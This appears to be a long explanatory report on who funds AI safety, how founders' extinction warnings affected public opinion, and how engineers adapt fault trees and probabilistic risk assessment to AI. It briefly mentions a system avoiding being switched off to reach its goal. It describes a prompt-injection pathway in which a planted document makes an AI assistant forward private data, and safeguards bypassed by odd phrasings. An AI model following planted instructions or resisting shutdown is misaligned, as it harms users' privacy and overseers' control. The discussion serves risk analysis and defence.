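Apart from the co-founders' pledge, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026. The company owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will start paying out. About half of its employees also take part in a share donation scheme, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion on that date, not counting the co-founders' pledge. Again, nobody has set aside a specific part of this for AI safety.

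Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the frontier AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. The co-founders' $112 billion pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, but Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so several donors could become poorer at once. One commenter thought this might not matter so much, since money for AI safety would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. That is plausible if slower progress caused the crash, but less so if prices fell for some other reason while the models kept improving. The organisations that Coefficient is now helping to grow would also have larger payrolls to meet.

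### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is not a founder spending a personal fortune, but its wealth has the same source. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand and got its present stake only in October, when OpenAI finished restructuring.

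Very little of the $41 million was for existential risk. Most of it went to community groups through the foundation's People-First AI Fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a second round, which gives $50 million to 163 non-profits for community support services, the arts and local journalism.

Larger sums are coming from the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", but did not say how much each would receive. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation now lists programmes for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. It describes the AI resilience programme as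 support for technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That could include work on loss of human control, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the board in September 2026. It could equally include ordinary security and reliability work. Until the foundation publishes a breakdown, there is no good way to say how much of the $25 billion counts as existential risk funding.

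Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would spend about $40 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations. He said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient would receive.

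### What a total of $2.879 billion contains

The best-known attempts to add up the field's money come from one of its critics, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. She argues that fear of AI owes much to a network of hundreds of organisations, and that a few donors linked to effective altruism pay for a large part of that network. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The donors she named were Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and the total at that time was more than $1 billion.

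Even that earlier total depended heavily on one gift, Buterin's donation of a joke currency to the Future of Life Institute, which the institute reported as worth $665 million. In a post copied in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved web pages, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries of the public data had reached $500 million and $883 million without the gift, and about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion with it. More than half of the lower total was therefore this one gift, counted at its reported value whether or not the institute had spent the money.

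In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding, which totals $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71 per cent of this, or $2.04 billion, and all other donors together account for about $0.84 billion. The total includes both grants already made and grants only expected.

The second point matters a lot because Coefficient's spending is rising steeply. If, for example, the map includes the full $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, removing it would cut the total to $1.88 billion and Coefficient's share to about 56 per cent. The correction depends on how much of the $1 billion the map includes, and how much of it Coefficient had already committed by October.

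The Bull Moose Project, a conservative American campaign group, reached a far higher total. It counted $5.9 billion already spent by a network centred on Coefficient and another $37.8 billion pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the New York Post's account of these figures, calls that account deceptive. The $5.9 billion is very unlikely to be for AI safety alone, because it is twice Weiss-Blatt's total, which already includes future grants, and not far below what Coefficient has given to all causes, including malaria and farm animals.

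| What is counted | Total, in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments in 2024 and 2025 | 0.5 |
| Weiss-Blatt's map without Coefficient | 0.8 |
| The map without $1 billion for 2026 | 1.9 |
| The whole map | 2.9 |
| Bull Moose Project, money spent | 5.9 |
| Bull Moose Project, spent and pledged | 43.7 |

Weiss-Blatt's main claim, that the money comes from a small number of people, is better supported than the total. Coefficient supplies more than half of the money on either version of the map, and most of its funding comes from one couple. Grant totals can't show whether the money produced the public's distrust, which is a separate claim.

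Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale of November 2026, about 28 times the total of all past and projected grants on Weiss-Blatt's map. That money is available to spend, and some of it will presumably pay for Anthropic's own safety research, so the ratio doesn't compare spending on safety with spending on more capable models. If Anthropic spent just 4 per cent of the proceeds on safety, that would be more than the map's total.

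## What have founders done to public awareness of these risks?

Sacks's charge that public distrust of AI was manufactured is partly a claim about timing. Founders began to warn the public about existential risks in 2000, and donors gave almost all of the money on Weiss-Blatt's map after that. The warnings made news for more than twenty years without visibly changing public opinion. Opinion shifted in 2023, but the warnings are only one possible reason.

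### Warnings before ChatGPT

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying germ or machine can go on spreading after a single mistake. Joy also thought that small groups would soon be able to make such things, because the work would require knowledge rather than rare materials and large factories. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, a policy he called relinquishment.

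Joy had no organisation, donor or list of signatures behind him. The essay started a long argument, but no government adopted relinquishment as a general policy. In a well-known reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had ignored how laws, markets and public opinion change a technology as it develops.

Elon Musk's 2014 warnings about AI were also personal opinions. In August he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat, compared building it to "summoning the demon", and suggested national or international oversight. No such oversight followed. Three months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

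The institute's open letter of January 2015, which came out of a conference in Puerto Rico, was much milder. The signers asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and attached a list of topics. They included Musk, Tallinn, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and thousands of others. A researcher could sign without believing that AI might kill anyone, which probably helped attract people who built AI for a living. The letter led fairly directly to the research grants that Musk funded.

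*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier studies and reports that press coverage of AI began to grow quickly sometime between 2014 and 2016. Musk's warnings came in that period, but so did a run of technical successes, such as DeepMind's victory over a champion at the board game Go. Most of the studies found that the coverage was positive overall, so even if the warnings drew attention to AI, they did not make the coverage mostly negative.

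### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which by then had Buterin's gift to draw on, published its pause letter. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes the letter's main demand, that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Tallinn, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world.

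The companies kept training their AI models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty to regulate AI, notes in parentheses that "there was no pause".

Many signers had reasons other than fear of extinction. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT course paper, describes the views of a sample of early signers, who read and approved its account of them. According to Wired's report on the project, many were mainly worried about the speed of the race between companies. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many experts expected a catastrophe.

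On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, as well as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bill Gates. The statement did not specify what should be done, by when or by whom, so people who disagreed about all three could support it.

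In the same year the White House and 10 Downing Street took up the subject, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement can't have caused all of this, because the White House had already called in the heads of the main AI companies in early May.

There was also a backlash. Nature ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, who had founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that even a fairly small chance of a catastrophe deserves serious attention when the catastrophe would be very large.

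### Founders who thought the warnings were wrong

Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg answered a question about Musk's warnings during a live video in July 2017. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this pretty irresponsible. He argued that AI could diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, so anyone who slowed it down would be responsible for the people it could have saved. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

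Zuckerberg has since become somewhat more cautious. In a July 2025 public note, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that his company, Meta, would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He did not call for a slowdown.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that powerful AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. He accepted that the debate was valid, but thought the worried side overlooked how AI could help people avoid destroying themselves in other ways. In the terms of Leigh's lecture, Bezos expects more capable AI to greatly increase defensive capacity. That hope is reasonable for vaccines and software security, but less obviously so for loss of control, where the AI used for defence could itself be the danger.

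The most thorough attack on these warnings came from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs a large venture capital firm. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. It argued that living things have goals because evolution gave them a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster. Believers in AI risk reply that a system competently pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without its own drive to survive, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 went further, describing deaths as a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but somebody held it back. In 2025 his firm helped to start a campaign group with over $100 million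 to oppose strict AI laws.

### Calls for a halt in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had gone well beyond asking for a six-month pause and was calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public clearly supported the project (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required companies to show first that the technology was safe.

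More than 700 people had signed when the statement appeared on 22 October, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 that evening, and the figure had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Wozniak and the Virgin founder Richard Branson. The organisers also found signatories far outside technology, including Prince Harry, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 22-word statement of 2023 but did not sign this one. Silicon Valley did not heed the new call, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that it had not heeded the earlier call for a pause either.

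The BBC released a clip of its interview with Tallinn on Saturday 5 December 2026 and showed the full conversation on Laura Kuenssberg's programme the next day. He said that unless AI remained under human control he expected "extinction in the next few years", as Dina reports, and that no government had realised what was about to happen. He wanted governments to pause the training of new models while they and researchers worked on better safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). When asked for signs of progress, he pointed to the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

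Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected a new AI law on the same programme. He feared that Britain might pass one and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and he did not want to legally require independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could cost the government's AI Security Institute its early access to American models. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed, saying that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

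Zuckerberg and Andreessen had said the danger was imaginary, whereas Reynolds objected that no single country could remove it. He told the BBC it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). Tallinn can hardly have caused this change alone, since it began before he spoke. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The head of MI6 had also asked for testing before release to become normal. But as recently as October, the AI minister had complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

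### What newspapers printed

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They used software to label the role AI played in about 49,000 sentences, such as a speaker, a tool or a source of danger. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch. Writers linked AI with danger more often, and quoted more experts and political leaders.

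The period the researchers studied ended on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so their results provide almost no evidence about that statement's effect. The pause letter came out within the period, but nearly four months after ChatGPT. The researchers also warn that they can't establish what caused the change.

As newspapers covered the dangers of AI more, they still wrote mostly about risks other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news about AI risks into categories that could overlap. In North America, 50.9 per cent of the coverage dealt with risks to society, 32.9 per cent with legal and rights-related risks, and 6.7 per cent with existential risks. The existential share in Europe was 9.0 per cent, among the highest of any region. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found something similar in Sweden, where articles about short-term risks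 increased much more from January 2023 than articles about long-term ones. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil, found much of their AI coverage nuanced and critical, contrary to the common idea that journalists simply hyped AI. It also describes a recurring assumption in the three newspapers that AI would arrive whatever anyone did, but that the outcome was still open. That assumption is awkward for someone like Tallinn, who needs people to believe that governments can stop the training.

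### What people told pollsters

Surveys of Americans generally find more concern than excitement about AI, though many people feel both equally, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The table shows poll responses to the founders' statements or similar proposals. The first row comes from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which treats the 2023 letters together; the next two come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*; and the last two come from Hardin.

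| Year | People asked | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,407 paid online respondents in the US | The letters of 2023 | 59% |
| 2023 | 1,001 US voters | The extinction statement | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The extinction statement | about 40% |
| 2025 | US national poll | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| 2025 | The same poll | Robust regulation of AI | 73% |

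About 70 per cent of voters agreed with the 22-word statement, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard students did, so the result depends a lot on who is asked. The pollsters' own views may also affect it. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the voter poll, and the Future of Life Institute, which released the 2025 poll, both campaign for stricter rules. Agreeing with a statement about priorities also commits people to nothing, so someone can want AI to be a global priority and still vote on house prices.

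Campaigners sometimes read too much into these numbers. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll had found that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development, but the other 95 per cent included people who were unsure or wanted only modest rules. In the same poll, 64 per cent favoured holding back superintelligence.

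### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

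The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

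The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range.

Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could easily be chance once corrected for the number of tests. The best evidence for distraction is one result from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed significance after the same correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

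In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. They provide less evidence about the version that matters most in politics, in which the two harms compete for policymakers' attention. People can give high ratings to both, but a minister has limited time and a parliament can pass only so many laws. Reading five headlines in a few minutes also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

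### Why did concern rise?

Three causes could explain the rise in public concern: the founders' warnings, the scientists' warnings, and people's own experience with AI since ChatGPT. Pew Research Center surveys help to separate these causes because Pew has asked Americans the same question for years. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in August 2023 and was 50 per cent in June 2025.

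People's own use of AI does not explain this pattern well. Nearly all of the jump in concern had happened by the summer of 2023, when only about 18 per cent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. By June 2025, 34 per cent had tried it, but concern had not risen further. (Use may have reassured some people and alarmed others, leaving the average unchanged.) News coverage of ChatGPT could still have caused much of the jump, since people who had never used it often heard about it.

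The founders' warnings did not have a comparable effect on their own. Joy wrote in a famous magazine and Musk had an enormous following, but concern was still below 40 per cent eight years after Musk's remarks. In 2023 prominent scientists joined in. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* recounts how Hinton left Google and began a campaign to persuade governments and citizens that AI might lead to human extinction. Scientists who have spent their careers building the technology are harder to dismiss than entrepreneurs who have read about it. A few such scientists can also attract much of the press coverage. One earlier study in the review by Ryazanov and colleagues found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space that British and American media gave to such experts.

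ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings came within months of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which of them raised public awareness. Most likely, ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general, and the scientists then made it respectable to worry about extinction. The founders' own words probably mattered least, and the organisations they funded mattered more, because these included both of the groups that published the 2023 statements the scientists signed.

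Most of the concern that Pew measures is probably not about extinction. If people worry more about jobs and false information, as they did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings about extinction can explain only part of the rise.

### Are the warnings product hype?

Critics accuse companies of calling their products dangerous as a form of advertising, because anything that could end the world must be very powerful. They also accuse leading companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. *Measuring the Machine* collects examples from 2023. Some critics said that the signers of the extinction statement wanted a "moat" against competitors, and the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some signers ran the companies and could have paused whenever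 they liked.

These charges fit some warnings much better than others. Joy had little to gain commercially from relinquishment. The pause proposed in the letter would have hurt OpenAI most, because it was in the lead, and helped anyone trying to catch up, including Musk. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. He may still have been sincere, since he had been saying similar things for nine years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports his explanation that the race would happen with or without him.

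The extinction statement is the easiest warning to explain as publicity. Signing it required no sacrifice from the chief executives and made their products sound important. Three weeks later, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the AI Act. That fits a company that wanted credit for worrying without having to follow strict new rules. It counts against the moat theory, in which companies seek regulation to hold back competitors, because strict rules would have burdened small rivals more than OpenAI. But Hinton, who signed the same statement, had quit his job at Google and had no such product to promote.

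Tallinn's position is harder to interpret. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) notes that he led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. A halt to training would probably cost him a great deal, because investors pay for Anthropic's shares largely in the expectation of better models and faster growth. He even welcomed a government decision that kept one of the company's models off the market. His motive could still be commercial, since he would let companies go on selling their existing models, which would freeze the competition while Anthropic was ahead. But a lead is worth much less if the technology can't improve. A commercial motive is more plausible if he expects governments to ignore him, because the warning would then be free advertising, but nothing in his record since 2009 suggests that this is why he gives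 it.

Critics also make claims about the effects of founders' warnings, which could be true even if every founder is sincere. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff argued that year that the story of a superintelligent takeover draws attention away from the power a few companies already have. Others say that talk of extinction brings in investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rush of investment then made more people worry about extinction. The order of events in 2023 supports this, since the boom had begun before either statement appeared.

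The optimists have their own interests, since they stand to lose money if governments take Tallinn's advice. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Meta spends heavily on building AI, and Bezos became co-chief executive of an AI start-up in 2025.

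## How do engineers analyse a risk that has never happened?

Neither Tallinn nor Andreessen can settle their disagreement by pointing to past cases, because AI has never caused a global catastrophe. Engineers in older industries face a milder form of the same problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation rules that require the probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so testing alone can't show that it meets this requirement.

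Engineers split the possible accident into smaller events that do happen, such as a pump failing to start, and work out how likely those events are to occur together. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), works only if the engineers have thought of the right events and understand how they combine.

### Hazards come before probabilities

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A risk is a hazard together with the likelihood and severity of the harm. Gas leaking into a kitchen is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to light a match and how many people are in the house.

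Hazard analysis is a systematic search for states that could lead to an accident. In a chemical plant, a team may go through the drawings pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if each one had no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. The questions are deliberately repetitive so that the team considers faults nobody was worried about.

A system can also be dangerous while doing exactly what its designers wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a driverless car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement could change lanes in time for the turn and still cause a crash. Khlaaf, a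 safety engineer, therefore does not accept alignment with human values as a substitute for hazard analysis.

### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. No American nuclear power station had yet released enough radiation to harm large numbers of people, so there were no such accidents to count.

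An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and works forwards. It branches on whether the electric power stays on, whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building holds the radiation in. Engineers calculate the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities along its branches.

A fault tree runs backwards from an unwanted event, such as "the emergency cooling fails", to its possible causes. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the tree combines them in one of two ways:

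- AND, if both must happen: p × q
- OR, if either is enough: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small

Engineers then look for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the unwanted event. A cause that can produce it alone usually deserves attention first. Engineers can use the two kinds of tree together, because a fault tree for the emergency cooling gives the probability for that branch of the event tree.

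The study put the chance of a melted reactor core at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had named small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, so its ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the overall chance of a meltdown.

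### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that someone sends an AI system a dangerous request on a given day. The model is trained to refuse, and a separate filter checks its answers. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. (All these numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the probability of harm that day is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Now suppose that the filter fails half the time when the model does. The probability becomes

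0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005

which is fifty times higher.

| | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fails when the model has failed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Harm on a given day | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Harm at least once in a year | 0.4% | 17% |
| Expected double failures in 1,000 dangerous test requests | 0.1 | 5 |

Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the difference, because each fails 1 time in 100 in both columns. In the linked case, most of the filter's failures are on requests that have already got past the model. To find this out, the company has to send the same dangerous requests through both safeguards.

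Linked failures usually have a shared cause. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle when the flame set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, because their cables ran through the same space. Two AI safeguards can have a similar weakness if they were trained on the same data or built from the same model. An odd phrasing that gets past one will then often get past the other.

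A third safeguard helps a lot only if it is a different type from the first two. If it fails independently 1 time in 100, it cuts the risk in the linked case from 0.0005 to 0.000005. Another filter of the same type, which fails half the time when the first two fail, cuts it only to 0.00025.

The Reactor Safety Study sometimes accounted for shared causes of failure by taking the geometric mean of the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates. For the two safeguards here, the chance that both fail is then the square root of 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.001, which makes the daily risk 0.0001. This is ten times the risk for independent safeguards and a fifth of the risk for linked ones. The Lewis panel criticised the method because nothing about the equipment supports the number it gives.

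Risk models for AI often skip even this step. Most assume that the quantities in them are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links properly takes a lot of work, since five quantities have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten have 45.

### Where the trees strain

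Fault trees suit hardware best, because a part such as a valve sticks more or less at random, and engineers who have watched thousands of valves know how often. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, because a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. Counting random breakdowns does little to reveal such a flaw.

AI adds further difficulties. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. The system may also fail in a way that nobody drew on the tree, and a failure rate measured in one version may not hold after the next update. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, who helped to grade six AI companies for the institute: "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety".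 Russell doubts that such a guarantee is possible for giant black boxes trained on vast quantities of data.

Defenders of fault trees can argue that engineers don't need to see inside the model. Engineers can treat it as one component, measure how often it fails in tests, and add access controls, monitoring and human review to the tree as other components. Even if every number in the tree is a guess, it can still show that safety depends on a single filter. This argument is good for ordinary misuse but weaker for a determined attacker, who looks for the inputs that the tests missed.

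### PRA for AI, step by step

Wisakanto and colleagues work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. Their framework, "PRA for AI", keeps the step-by-step reasoning of the nuclear industry but gives up on precise probabilities. In outline, it works like this:

1. The assessors describe the system, choose a period such as one year or five, and decide how deep to go.
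2. They go through the system's aspects under four headings: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" (such as internet access), and the parts of society it could affect. They ask what harm would become possible if one aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. They look both for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous, and for harm from incompetence.
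3. They trace pathways from each aspect to real harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.
4. They place each outcome in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten.
5. They write down their assumptions, their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.
6. If several people take part, they make separate estimates first, then discuss large disagreements. The final result uses the highest estimate that still seems well justified.
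7. A spreadsheet turns the bands into risk levels from 0 to 9 and produces a report card, along with a table of all the scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

One of the framework's example pathways begins with an AI assistant that can add outside documents to its store of information. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and forwards private data to someone who should not have it. No single step is dramatic, and testing the model alone could easily miss the danger.

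The bands avoid false precision, but they do not correct a wrong assumption. In the example of the two safeguards, the yearly risk is 0.4 per cent if the safeguards are independent and 17 per cent if they are linked, a difference of two likelihood bands. If the harm were more than 700 deaths, the risk level would be 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

The severity scale is too coarse at the top for existential risk. Its highest band starts at 500 million deaths, and its examples include a third world war. Humanity could recover from many disasters in that band, so a top score does not distinguish a global catastrophic risk from an existential one.

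One of the rules for combining estimates can overstate the risk, and another can understate it. Choosing the highest justified estimate guards against complacency, but it gives extra weight to the most worried assessor, much as the S-process gives extra weight to the most enthusiastic recommender. The report card shows the worst pathway in each group rather than the sum. Ten separate pathways with a 1 in 1,000 chance each add up to about 1 in 100, but the headline level would be the same as for one of them. Readers would see the difference only in the full table of scenarios.

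Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Assessors struggle to tell one very small probability from another, there is usually no record to check their estimates against, and two teams may not get the same result. The long list of example hazards can also make assessors less likely to think of others. Wisakanto and colleagues answer that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than a precise answer to the wrong one, and that a rough order of magnitude is enough for many decisions when the possible harm is enormous. That is a reasonable defence of using the framework to find neglected dangers, but a less convincing one for declaring a system safe because its score fell below some limit.

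When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and they still planned to publish full case studies. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper, so their verdict is not independent.

Founders' money probably helped to pay for CARMA, the organisation behind the framework. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists general support for CARMA, without stating the amount, and much of the institute's money came from Buterin. General support is not tied to a project, so the grant does not show that the institute paid for the framework, and the framework's acknowledgements list no funder. Richard Mallah, one of the framework's four authors, also works part-time for the institute, which he joined in 2014, according to SCAI's *Richard MALLAH*.

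### Scenarios or networks?

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance for a workshop on AI risk modelling. They then compared two ways of quantifying a risk pathway. They focused mainly on the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control.

Scenario-based estimation starts with a concrete story, for example one in which criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. A simple version of the calculation is

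expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

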